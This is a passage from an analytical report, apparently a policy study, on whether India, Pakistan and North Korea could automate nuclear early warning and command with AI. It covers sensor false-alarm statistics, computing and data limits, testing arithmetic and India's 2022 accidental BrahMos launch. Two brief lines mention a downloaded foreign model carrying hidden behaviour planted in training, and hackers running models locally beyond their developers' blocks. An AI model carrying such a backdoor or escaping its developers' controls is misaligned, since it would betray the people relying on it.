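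The false alarm shows why the larger nuclear powers want two kinds of sensor to detect an attack before they trust the warning. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects echoes from solid objects. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm on the satellite but gives no radar echo, and a flock of birds can cause one on radar but has no rocket exhaust for the satellite to detect. Saltini and colleagues report that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two different and independent sensor systems detect a threat.

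Russia has a similar rule, with an exception. When both satellites and radars report an attack, the General Staff sends a preliminary command that connects the communications link to the nuclear forces. Mian and colleagues, citing the analyst Pavel Podvig, note that radars alone can trigger the attack signal if they reliably detect two or more launches.

Two sensors can confirm that a missile exists, but not that it is part of an attack. In 1995 Russian warning systems detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before officials realised that the rocket was harmless. Because the rocket was real, a second sensor could have made the warning look more convincing. Under an agreement, India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests since 2005. This lowers the risk of mistaking a test for an attack, but the agreement doesn't cover cruise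 missiles.

As far as is publicly known, none of the three states could meet the American standard with its own sensors. India could require two radars to agree, perhaps one on the ground and one in the air. This would catch an error from a broken receiver, but bad weather or jamming might cause errors in both.

### How much to trust an alarm

If attacks are rare enough, most alarms from even a very good sensor will be false. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the chance of a missile attack in any one hour of a crisis is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 95% of attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in any hour without an attack.

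If an attack came in 1,000 out of ten million hours, a sensor that detected 95% of attacks would detect 950 of them. If the sensor also gave a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours without an attack, it would produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 950 of its 10,949 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Attacks detected | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95% | 9% |
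| Either of two independent sensors | 99.75% | 5% |
| Both of two independent sensors | 90% | 99% |
| Both sensors, when a tenth of each one's false alarms affect the other too | 90% | 47% |

Requiring both sensors to agree turns a poor alarm into a very good one, but it doubles the share of attacks that go undetected, from about 5% to about 10%. A state with an insecure arsenal might prefer an alarm that either sensor can trigger, which misses almost no attacks, even though 19 out of 20 alarms are false.

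The last row shows how much depends on the sensors being independent. In January 1968 an American B-52 bomber crashed near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber flying there so that its crew could confirm whether the radar had been attacked if it went silent. According to Mian and colleagues, who cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, a crash that damaged the radar would have cut off both sources at once and looked like a Soviet attack. A shared power supply, a computer virus or one faulty program that processes both signals could have the same effect. Mian and colleagues also warn that backup sensors make a system harder to predict and can make leaders overconfident in it.

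The result also depends heavily on the starting guess about how likely an attack is. If the chance of attack were 1 in 100 in each hour, a single sensor's alarm would be right about 91% of the time. A frightened leader and a calm one could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm. For an automated system, someone would have to choose this guess in advance or write a rule for changing it as a crisis developed. No state has enough experience of nuclear attack to do this with confidence.

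From 1977 to 1984 the American early-warning system averaged 2,598 warnings of possible missile attack a year. About 5% of them, or one every three days, needed further analysis. Mian and colleagues list causes of false alarms ranging from geese to the rising moon. In one well-known case in 1980, American officers were supposed to assess a warning in three minutes but took eight to rule it out, which is long enough for a missile to fly from Sargodha to Delhi.

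### Can AI buy time?

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. The American company Northrop Grumman was developing it in 2024. Agahi adds that AI could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. The Indian analysts Patil and Rawat (2025), in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, also expect AI to reduce false alarms.

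In the Delhi example, AI could do nothing about the first 87 seconds, when the missile is below the radar's horizon. It might save a few of the 20 seconds needed for tracking. It would save the most time on the assessment, which takes American officers about three minutes. If software did this in ten seconds, the prime minister would have about three minutes to decide instead of 20 seconds. But he would have to accept the software's assessment, because having officers check it would use up most of the time gained.

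Better software also can't replace a missing sensor, because even perfect software can't find an attack in data that was never collected. In the invented example, if AI removed nine out of ten false alarms from a single sensor without missing any more attacks, an alarm would be right about 49% of the time, compared with 99% when two independent sensors agree. A state that could afford either the software or a second sensor, but not both, would do better to buy the sensor.

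Agahi points out that AI may also lack the knowledge of political context needed to decide whether a launch is a real threat. Petrov's judgement about the five missiles, for example, came from his idea of how the United States would fight, which was not in the satellite data.

AI might add more warning time before a launch than after one. Imaging satellites can show launchers leaving their bases hours or days before a launch, though they can't detect a missile in flight. In 2003, Mian and colleagues estimated that continuously watching the 1,100 kilometres between Karachi and Islamabad would take about 100 satellites of the kind then available, and would work only in daylight and clear weather. India had already evaded such satellites by hiding its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests. Satellites are now far more numerous, and some use radar to image the ground through cloud. Software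 that searches their images could give leaders useful early warning.

A country may move launchers out of their bases without preparing to attack. Pakistan would probably disperse its missiles if India mobilised its army, whether it meant to fire them or only to stop India from destroying them. An AI system could report that movement quickly and accurately, but India's leaders would still have to work out what Pakistan intended.

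## Computing, data and skilled staff

India, Pakistan and North Korea could build crude automation with old electronics, but machine learning needs processors to run the software, examples for it to learn from, and engineers who can tell when its output is wrong. All three states can now download a capable general-purpose model for free. However, they lack records of nuclear attacks to train it on and officers who understand both the software and the launch procedure. These two shortages limit them more than the shortage of chips, which gets most of the attention.

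### SIPRI's judgments in 2020

Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, compared eight nuclear-armed states for SIPRI. They judged Pakistan the least able of the eight to use then-recent advances in AI for nuclear deterrence. They placed India in the early phases of military adoption and concluded that AI did not yet play a crucial role in its nuclear weapon systems. North Korea had active researchers but was short of hardware and data. The study predates recent chatbots and downloadable models, but it has the clearest figures on where each state started.

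| | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | 30 billion rupees ($480 million) for emerging technologies in 2018/19 | 367 million rupees ($3.3 million) for AI in 2018 | Unknown |
| People | About 29,000 AI professionals; more than 300 staff at the defence ministry's AI laboratory | No count of engineers; a target of 100,000 AI students | No count of engineers; 85 new departments in 37 universities, some of them in fields related to AI |
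| Main shortages | Affordable computing, usable data, experts in newer methods | Engineers, money, home-made hardware and software | Imported hardware, data from outside the country |

Boulanin and colleagues compare Pakistan's $3.3 million with India's $480 million, a ratio of about 1 to 145. This exaggerates the gap, because India's figure covered all emerging technologies, not just AI. Pakistan's figure is also uncertain. The study converts the country's three-year allocation of 1.1 billion rupees to $6.7 million and the 2018 share of 367 million rupees to $3.3 million, which implies two exchange rates. India was clearly spending far more, but these figures don't show how much more.

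One estimate in the study was that only 4% of India's AI professionals had worked on newer methods such as deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. If that share applied to all 29,000, India had fewer than 1,200 people with this experience, spread across the whole economy. High computing costs also led many Indian AI companies to register abroad, out of reach of government laboratories. The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, a defence laboratory, did have relevant experience, having worked on command and communications systems since 1986.

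Pakistan was trying to build its workforce almost from nothing. President Arif Alvi started an AI education programme in December 2018, but Pakistan's president has no executive power, so progress depended on the government. In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei gave the programme's trainers an eight-day course. A new robotics centre was to have laboratories at 13 universities, with less than $500,000 for each. Boulanin and colleagues thought these measures were too small, and reported that the best students often left to work for foreign universities or companies.

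North Korea's record was more mixed. From 1997 its Korea Computer Center developed a program that played the board game go and won six international computer championships. By 2016 researchers at Kim Il Sung University were publishing on neural networks for speech recognition, though the SIPRI study describes that work as an imitation of foreign research. The study found no public evidence that North Korea had applied machine learning or autonomy to its nuclear forces.

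SIPRI's tables of "AI in use" can mislead a reader who takes AI to mean machine learning. They include the terrain-matching guidance on Pakistan's Babur cruise missiles, which compares the ground below with a stored map. American missiles did this decades earlier with ordinary programming. SIPRI also lists Pakistan's "fully automated" command support system, but says automation's role in it is unclear. It considered Pakistan unlikely to pursue full automation of nuclear command.

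### Chips, electricity and public money

India's computing has improved most since then. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a civilian programme budgeted at about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. By late 2025 the government said the programme was offering researchers and companies more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in machine learning, at subsidised prices. This partly fixes the shortage that SIPRI described. The defence ministry has had a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency since 2019. It gave the agency one billion rupees a year (about $12 million at recent exchange rates), a small budget for armed forces as large as India's.

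India's Nuclear Command Authority would not run its software on civilian chips in a shared commercial service, so the armed forces would need their own machines in protected sites. A few hundred chips would be enough, and India can afford them. Its access to foreign technology also became easier in January 2025, when the United States removed three Indian nuclear organisations from its list of restricted buyers.

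Pakistan has announced a lot, but it is hard to tell how much it has built. In May 2025 the government set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for bitcoin mining and AI data centres, and in July the cabinet approved a national AI policy that aims to train a million people by 2030. The electricity is of little use for AI without chips, and the trainees may not become highly skilled or stay in Pakistan. The air force's AI centre, which dates from 2020, is better evidence of military interest, but public information doesn't show what it has delivered or whether it works with the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the nuclear arsenal.

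Pakistan depends heavily on China for military technology. China supplied 55% of its arms imports in 2008–18, according to Boulanin and colleagues, and 81% in 2020–24, according to later SIPRI figures. Boulanin and colleagues expected Pakistan to acquire advanced AI from foreign suppliers too. This could happen quickly, as a purchased air-defence system may come with its software already trained. American restrictions also push Pakistan towards Chinese suppliers. In December 2024 Washington imposed sanctions on the National Development Complex, the state body it holds responsible for Pakistan's long-range missile programme.

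Alvi warned that consumers of foreign AI would be "totally dependent on foreign software and hardware even at crucial times". For nuclear command, revealing secrets to a supplier is a greater danger than being refused spare parts. Chinese engineers would need to know Pakistan's launch procedures to fit a system to them, and the Strategic Plans Division has strong reasons not to disclose them. Chinese help is therefore likely to go further in surveillance and air defence than in nuclear command.

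North Korea faces the tightest limits on hardware. In *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (The Diplomat, 2026), the political scientist Khang Vu writes that the Workers' Party congress in February 2026 was the first to stress bringing AI into the armed forces. The plan covers every service, including the Strategic Force, which operates the nuclear missiles. Vu argues that North Korea can't get enough advanced GPUs for large-scale training, despite some smuggling. He also reports that it generated only 4.2% as much electricity as South Korea in 2024, which he considers too little to power the data centres.

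Vu is right about large-scale training, but his electricity figure doesn't rule out smaller projects. South Korea generates roughly 600 terawatt-hours a year, so 4.2% of that is about 25 terawatt-hours, or an average of nearly 3 gigawatts. The following estimates are rough:

- A training cluster of 100,000 advanced chips might draw 150 megawatts, about 5% of North Korea's average output. It would need that power without interruption, in a country where blackouts are common.
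- A hundred servers with eight such chips each would draw about one megawatt. A military that gets electricity before everyone else could supply that, with diesel generators if necessary.

North Korea's known chips are mostly old. Daily NK's *North Korea releases details about development of real-time license plate recognition technology* reports that researchers built the software to run on ordinary processors, apparently because they lacked good graphics cards. Laboratories at Kim Il Sung University were using the GTX-980, a gaming card from 2014. More recently, the political scientist Kim Sang-bae writes in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, a newspaper column, that the country reportedly uses older server GPUs, consumer graphics cards and phone processors to help analyse reconnaissance images, track targets and control drones.

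South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy found that North Korean researchers had, since the late 1990s, developed lightweight programs that recognise faces, track several objects at once and analyse speech using little power and data, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025). The institute later judged from university publications that North Korea had probably made several of these techniques work in practice, according to a summary by the Human Rights Foundation. Tracking several objects is the closest of these skills to missile warning, but following people on a camera feed is much easier than following warheads on a noisy radar.

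UN sanctions ban the export of much of this equipment to North Korea and restrict scientific cooperation with it. Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, said cooperation "faces significant obstacles" because AI is a core target of the sanctions. In the same interview, reported in The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025), he announced that North Korea was sending students, interns and researchers to Russia and other countries. He had a motive to blame sanctions for slow progress, but his account fits what outsiders have found.

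The sanctions also don't completely cut North Korea off from foreign expertise. Exame's *Coreia do Norte apresenta chatbot que proíbe perguntas sobre política* (2026) reports that some North Korean AI researchers have worked with academics abroad, including in China. Kim Sang-bae considers China the main channel for AI research and Russia the main channel for experience with drones and electronic warfare. The treaty that Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024 names AI as a field for cooperation. None of these sources reports that either country has helped North Korea automate nuclear command.

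### What a downloaded model provides

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, so that they can run the model on their own computers. Parameters are the internal numbers set during training, which is the expensive part of building a model. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A state that can't build a leading model can therefore get something close to one a few months later.

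A standard approximation shows how much computing this saves. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of training text, while producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token. Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- Training it took 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations.
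- An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 30 billion × 1,000, or about 6 × 10¹³ operations.

Training the model took as much arithmetic as producing 45 billion answers. A good gaming card performing 50 trillion operations a second would need about 1,700 years for the training, but only a little over a second for the arithmetic behind one answer. In practice the answer takes longer, because the card also has to keep fetching the parameters from its memory. If engineers compress each parameter to half a byte, the whole model takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on one modern gaming card. The old GTX-980 has four gigabytes, so it could hold a model of a few billion parameters.

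This greatly weakens the argument that a shortage of chips and power will keep North Korea from getting capable AI. It also weakens SIPRI's 2020 ranking, which treated the ability to develop AI as a large part of the ability to use it. A small team in Pakistan can now adapt a foreign model that would have been far beyond the means of the country's entire 2018 programme.

North Korea already seems to be building on foreign AI models. At a technology exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026, it showed Fountain of Wisdom, a chatbot that answers science and technology questions in Korean and English. Kim Il Sung University developed it with a Pyongyang company, and a banner at the exhibition called it "our style", a phrase that usually means home-made. But 38 North thinks the team most likely built it on a foreign open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, according to New Atlas'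 *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*.

That origin is only a reasonable guess. Exame stresses that no outsider has identified the model or the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* suggests that the developers could also have trained a model themselves, adapted one with their own data, attached a search system to approved documents, or just given an existing model new instructions. State media have since claimed more. The South Korean journalist Lee Yeong-jong reported in *北, 올해 '최우수 정보기술' 10개 선정...인공지능(AI) 두각* (2026) that a list of the year's ten best technology organisations praised the university's generative AI and another institute's cloud computing system. Such lists exist to advertise success, so they are poor evidence of quality.

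The evidence from North Korea's hackers is better, because outsiders can examine what they leave behind. The state hacking group Kimsuky has assembled tools for running AI models on its own machines, where the models' developers can't block it, according to Channel 24's *Хакеры из Северной Кореи автоматизировали свои атаки с помощью ИИ*. Nobody can take back a model that a state has already copied, which would matter a great deal in a war.

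Open-weight models can write ordinary software, so they might also help with rule-based systems. A state with few programmers could ask one to write the code that merges sensor reports or checks a launch message. The code might look professional and pass simple checks even if nobody on the team fully understood it. Better AI could therefore make crude automation easier to build without making it less brittle.

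Engineers would still have to fit a downloaded model into a command system. That means connecting it to old radars and radios, keeping it running after a power cut, and deciding what happens when it gives no answer. They would also have to secure it, since a foreign model might contain hidden behaviour planted during training. North Korea would face this risk because its model would probably come from the United States or China.

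Fountain of Wisdom illustrates the problem on a small scale. Its developers seem to have added a program that sorts each question by type before passing it to the model, and 38 North suggests that this program could also block forbidden subjects. Users still see an on-screen warning not to ask about politics and a statement that they are responsible for any misuse. The warning may be only a precaution, but it could also mean that the developers do not fully trust their control over the model.

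### Learning from attacks that never happened

A missile warning system needs far fewer than 30 billion parameters. Software that sorts radar tracks into missiles, aircraft and birds might have a few million, and a student could train it on one graphics card. Finding the training examples would be the difficult part. Data is therefore a much harder constraint than computing for missile warning, the task closest to nuclear launch.

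No state has sensor records of a large nuclear attack. The only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, each came from a single bomber. But the larger powers have records of false alarms. The American system alone produced more than 20,000 warnings between 1977 and 1984. As far as is publicly known, neither India, Pakistan nor North Korea has had a missile-warning network long enough to collect comparable records.

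Records of false alarms are useful, but software can't learn to recognise an attack from them alone. If a developer had 20,000 such records and none of attacks, a program that labelled every alert false would be right about all of them but would never detect an attack. The developer has to add examples of attacks, and there are only a few ways to get them.

One way to get training data on missile attacks is to simulate them, as Mian and colleagues did for a missile's flight from Sargodha to Delhi. Software trained on such simulations would reflect the modellers' assumptions about the missile, plus others about how many missiles an enemy would fire and whether it would jam the radar first. If the enemy did something else, the software would not have been trained for it. Vu writes that North Korea's navy, air force and nuclear forces would have to train their AI on simulations, and warns that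 such systems can fail when real data differ even slightly from the simulated data.

Simulation can also cause errors that are harder to notice. Real radar records contain interference, gaps and echoes from hills, whereas simulated ones are usually cleaner. If all the false alarms in the training data are real and all the attacks are simulated, the software may learn to tell real records from simulated ones. It would then score almost perfectly in development, but might dismiss a real attack as a false alarm because the radar record would have the same flaws as the real false alarms.

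Missile tests provide a few real examples. India and Pakistan notify each other before ballistic missile tests, so each knows when to point its sensors at the other's launch. But a test usually involves one missile on an ordinary path towards empty sea or desert, while an attack might involve dozens on low paths towards cities and bases. The fighting of May 2025 gave both countries records of missiles, drones and aircraft in combat, with jamming and confused reports. These records are probably the most valuable data that either country has. However, they come from four days of conventional fighting, so they can't show what a nuclear attack would look like, or whether it would look different on radar.

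Another possible source of training data is Russia's war in Ukraine. Vu expects North Korea to use this data mainly to train AI to identify targets, detect obstacles and recognise faces. He doubts that the data will transfer well to a war in Korea. Ukraine is large enough for years of trench warfare, while Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border with the North, and most war games for Korea assume a rapid, all-out war. North Korea would also get only the data Russia chose to share, and it has few reconnaissance systems of its own to fill the gaps.

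Vu may underrate this data when he calls the conflict largely a land war. Both sides have also fired large numbers of missiles and drones, and Russia's air defences have tracked Western-made missiles of kinds that an American-led force might use in Korea. The use of North Korea's own missiles in the war has also exposed faults that tests at home had missed or left uncorrected. The missiles performed poorly until Russian upgrades made them more accurate and less likely to fail in flight, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026).

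Even if Russia shared a lot of data, it would fit North Korea's needs badly. A radar's records depend on its frequency, its position and the land around it, so software trained on a Russian radar on the Ukrainian plain could misread signals from an older one in the Korean mountains. The data also would not help a dead hand tell a temporary loss of communication from a decapitation strike, and Vu fears that AI could confuse the two. To learn the difference, the system would need examples of both, but there are no examples of a strike destroying North Korea's leadership.

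Some developers would try to avoid the problem by training only on normal conditions and having the software flag anything unusual. This needs no examples of attacks and could help officers decide where to look, but it can't distinguish an attack from other unusual activity. In a crisis, nearly everything is unusual. Aircraft fly new routes, radars switch frequencies and units go silent on purpose, so the number of alerts would rise when officers had the least time to check them.

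General-purpose models don't solve this either. In *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (2025), a study of North Korea's cyber and AI strategy, the South Korean researcher Yun Hun-hui lists energy, hardware and a lack of data caused by the country's closed network as structural limits. An open-weight model gets around much of the data shortage, because its makers have already trained it on a vast amount of text from the internet. But that text doesn't include secret radar tracks or launch procedures, so a downloaded model could explain how an early-warning radar works but not how Pakistan's radars behave in the monsoon.

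Rule-based systems need no training data, but the people who write the rules still have no real cases from which to judge how many explosions, or how many minutes of silence, should count as proof.

### Engineers with clearances

Vu writes that North Korea "does not have a human resources problem", and a good deal of evidence supports him. The state picks out talented children to study computing and has used the graduates to build one of the world's most successful hacking operations. It is still expanding this training. According to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI*, a state newspaper reported in 2025 that universities were setting up AI departments, and Kim Il Sung University's institute said it wanted to use the technology behind ChatGPT to replace even intellectual labour.

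North Korea also gains skills from its citizens who work abroad under false identities. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) reports that some seek jobs at AI companies, where they learn about the technology and sometimes steal it. One such worker drew interest from about 20 companies in a single day, all for AI development roles. North Korea's military intelligence agency is reportedly setting up new AI units, including one called Research Center 227, near the universities that train such workers. These units seem meant to combine what workers learn abroad with research at home.

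The same account gives reasons for doubt. During an interview, the worker with the 20 prospects fed the questions to a language model and read out its answers. Getting a job that way is weak evidence that he could have done it. 38 North also describes a general preference for the easiest route, such as taking open-source projects and changing them very little. That works well for theft, where hackers lose little if an attempt fails and can try again, but a nuclear warning system might have to work the first time it was needed. 38 North expects North Korea to experiment with AI-based command structures for its strategic forces, but cites no such project.

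North Korea's research output suggests that it has few AI specialists. Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* counts 161 North Korean papers on AI from 2017 to 2023, against about 860,000 from China and 511,000 from the United States. The count leaves out North Korea's own journals, so the true figure is higher, but those journals could not plausibly close the gap. In NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, a defector with a programming background said that the main difficulties would be contact with foreigners, internet access and powerful hardware. All three limit how much a talented graduate can learn.

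For nuclear command, the number of AI graduates matters less than the number of people who understand both AI and how the nuclear forces operate. A missile officer would probably miss that a model had learned from radar tracks recorded only in summer, and an AI engineer who had never served with a missile unit would miss that a launch unit goes silent every time it drives through a certain valley. None of the three governments publishes how many people have both kinds of knowledge, but the number is probably small in each country.

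Secrecy makes the group smaller still, in a different way in each country:

- India's division of nuclear work between scientists and the armed forces means that few engineers can see the whole system. Boulanin and colleagues also found that India's defence industry suffered from poor collaboration between private companies and the state, and the best AI engineers mostly work for private companies.
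- Under Pakistan's regular screening of nuclear staff, an engineer with foreign degrees and friends abroad may find clearance hard to get, and can earn much more by leaving. The emigration that SIPRI described in 2020 would therefore hurt the nuclear forces more than it hurts the economy as a whole, though no public figures show how many such people Pakistan has lost.
- North Korea gets much of its most current knowledge from people who have lived abroad or worked online with foreigners. A regime that fears disloyalty may hesitate to let them near the nuclear forces. They also earn foreign currency and steal secrets, so putting them on a warning system has a cost.

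These limits are inferred from how each state treats its nuclear staff, and a determined government could get around them. North Korea could take ten of its best graduates, keep them in a guarded compound and teach them missile operations for years. They might well build a system, but if only they understood it, nobody else could check their work.

AI tools could make up for part of the shortage. An engineer with a good open-weight model can write code faster and get advice on unfamiliar problems without asking a foreigner, which helps states with few engineers most. But a security-cleared expert's main job is to notice what is wrong with a system that appears to work, which requires knowledge of the nuclear forces that no public model has.

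### How the constraints compare

The table gives the likely position in late 2026. "Strong" evidence means official records or several independent sources agree, "moderate" means one good source or a government figure that seems plausible, and "weak" means an inference or an old estimate.

| Constraint | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Ample for a military system; growing public supply (moderate) | Probably enough to run and adapt small models (weak) | Old and smuggled chips, enough to run small models but not to train large ones (moderate) |
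| Electricity | Not a barrier to a military system (moderate) | Not a barrier to a military system (weak) | Too little for large data centres, enough for a small cluster (moderate) |
| Access to open-weight models | Unrestricted (strong) | Unrestricted (strong) | Hackers run models locally (moderate); the state chatbot probably uses a foreign one (weak) |
| AI engineers | Many, though few knew newer methods in 2018 (moderate for then, weak for now) | Few in 2020, with the best often leaving (moderate for then, weak for now) | Many capable programmers, few research specialists (moderate) |
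| Engineers who also know nuclear operations | Probably few (weak) | Probably few (weak) | Probably few (weak) |
| Records of real nuclear attacks | None (strong) | None (strong) | None (strong) |
| Other warning data | Missile tests and the May 2025 fighting (weak on quantity and quality) | Missile tests and the May 2025 fighting (weak on quantity and quality) | Its own tests and whatever Russia shares from Ukraine (weak) |
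| Foreign dependence | Several suppliers, with access to American technology (moderate) | Heavy reliance on China for arms (strong) and probably for military AI (weak) | UN sanctions (strong), with some help from Russia and China (moderate) |

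## Testing and safe operation

Even if Pakistan or North Korea obtained the sensors, chips and engineers for a system that passes on launch authority after a decapitation strike, its builders would still need to know that it would act after a real strike and stay inactive in every crisis without one. They could learn little about either from experience, because crises are rare and no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a decapitation strike.

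### A thousand years of crises

A false trigger occurs when the system acts on a day without an attack. Suppose a government wants false triggers on fewer than 1 in 1,000 crisis days. If *p* is the chance of a false trigger on one such day, the chance of getting through *n* days without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, testers need a clean run so long that a system exactly that bad would manage it only 5% of the time:

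0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 2,995 days.

At three crisis days a year, that takes a thousand years. The table gives the claims that shorter records would support.

| Crisis days without a false trigger | Years needed at three a year | Highest false-trigger rate that testers could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 9.5% of crisis days |
| 300 | 100 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 998 | 0.1% |

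Three crisis days a year is an assumption, and a generous count gives about 14. The Kargil war, the ten-month standoff of 2001–02 and the shorter crises since then add up to roughly 400 days since India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. At that rate, the trial would take about 210 years. Even that estimate is too low, because days in the same crisis resemble each other. A system that worked in the first month of a standoff would probably work in the second, so the second month adds little evidence. The trial also has to start again whenever engineers change the software or replace a radar.

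A 1 in 1,000 chance of a false trigger per crisis day is not an especially strict standard. Over thirty years with three crisis days each, a system that only just met it would have a 9% chance of at least one false trigger.

Testers would need fewer trials to show that the system would act after a real strike, but such a demonstration is even less practical. To claim with 95% confidence that the system works in at least 95% of attacks, they would have to see it work in 59 attacks without a failure.

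This arithmetic limits what a clean record can prove, so a government that wanted to trust the system would need other evidence. It doesn't mean that any particular system is dangerous.

### Simulations, exercises and component tests

A computer can simulate 3,000 crisis days in an afternoon. If the system gives no false triggers on any of them, its builders can claim with 95% confidence that the false-trigger rate is below about 1 in 1,000 simulated days. To extend that claim to real crises, they have to assume the simulation contains everything that matters. Suppose 5% of real crisis days include something the simulation leaves out, such as an unfamiliar kind of jamming, and the system gives a false trigger on a tenth of those days. It would then fail on about 1 crisis day in 200, five times the claimed limit, and running the same simulation for another week would not reveal the problem.

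Component tests are more reliable because the parts behave much the same in a test as in a war. Technicians can open a code lock ten thousand times or heat a radio until it breaks. But if ten parts in a chain each work 99% of the time and their faults are unrelated, the whole chain will work only about 90% of the time. Testing parts separately also can't reveal a mistake in the connections between them.

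Exercises test the connections and the crews, and are more useful when outsiders design them to make the system fail. A cheaper test is to run the system for years without connecting it to any weapon and record when it would have acted. This produces data every day, but 3,000 days without a crisis would mostly show that the system behaves well in peacetime. None of the three governments has said that it tests nuclear command software this way.

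Andrew Fishberg, a robotics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in a chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025) that good average performance isn't enough for nuclear command, and that decision makers need guarantees about the worst case. He reports that it is becoming possible to prove such guarantees for some kinds of AI under standard operating conditions.

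Crude automation is easier to test. A rule with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible combinations, so one engineer could check them all. Testing becomes much harder if the rule also depends on the order of events, since ten successive readings of those inputs can occur in about 10³⁰ ways. Even a proof that the software follows its rules doesn't show that the rules are sensible.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays at the American warning centre, and officers took several minutes to establish that no attack was under way. To test a whole launch system, testers have to connect real equipment for each step up to some point short of firing, and make sure the test stops there.

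### India's accidental launch

On 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The launch happened during an exercise that air force inspectors were auditing, according to Businessworld. The missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu, but nobody died.

India's official explanation changed over the next two years. On 11 March the defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). Four days later the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that the missile system was very reliable and its safety procedures were "of the highest order", though he had ordered a review of them (Rediff, 2022). In August the air force announced that a court of inquiry had found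 that three officers departed from standard procedure, and the government dismissed them (Kadidal, *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*, 2022).

The physical cause became public in March 2024, when the air force replied to a lawsuit by one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma. Negi's *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan?* (2024) reports that the air force told the Delhi High Court the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box. The inquiry had heard 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024). The air force said the crew knew about the connectors but didn't stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act", as quoted in The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024).

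Sharma disputes who was responsible. In his answer to the court, as The Week summarised it, he made several claims:

- The procedure had "blatant gaps and ambiguities" about who should disconnect the missiles after a health check. As the engineering officer, he had no specific duty to do it.
- The commanding officer briefed the team on a mission with one missile, then changed it to three and told the operations officer but not Sharma.
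- The air force picks engineering officers for such weapons by training or experience. It has no similar criteria for operations officers, who can take command of a launcher after limited training.

His petition also accused the air force of blaming the squadron to hide a policy failure at headquarters, NDTV reported. Sharma has reason to blame others because he wants his dismissal overturned, while the air force, which was investigating itself, had reason to blame individuals. Both sides agree that someone left live missiles connected during an exercise, but they disagree about whether the crew broke a clear rule or worked under an unclear one. No court had settled this by April 2025, when the Delhi High Court noted in *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India* (2025) that neither side had filed written submissions and postponed the case until September.

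The Indian government avoided the ordinary dismissal process because it would have made sensitive and secret matters public, according to the government's reply in Q8India (2023). Secrecy about a missile launcher is understandable, but it left outsiders unable to check whether India had corrected the operating procedure or only removed the people involved.

If the official findings are right, the missile worked properly and launched because a link that should have been disconnected was still connected, so testing each component might have found nothing wrong. The same could happen in an automated nuclear system, where software might correctly carry out a command that reached it through a link somebody forgot to disconnect. The accident is weaker evidence about India's nuclear forces, which have their own codes and separate custody of warheads.

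Pakistan did not fire back (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). India admitted the launch only two days later, once Pakistan had publicised it, according to The Wire. Pakistan then demanded a joint investigation and asked whether India's armed forces or "rogue elements" had handled the missile (ttef.in). India's government later conceded in court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation (The Wire, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*).

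That restraint depended on the circumstances. A single missile crossed the border in peacetime and hit nothing important, and Pakistani officers had time to see that no others were following. An automated system with a rule about fast objects crossing the border might have treated the missile as an attack, and a human commander might have done the same during the fighting of May 2025.

### A loitering munition at Kirana Hills

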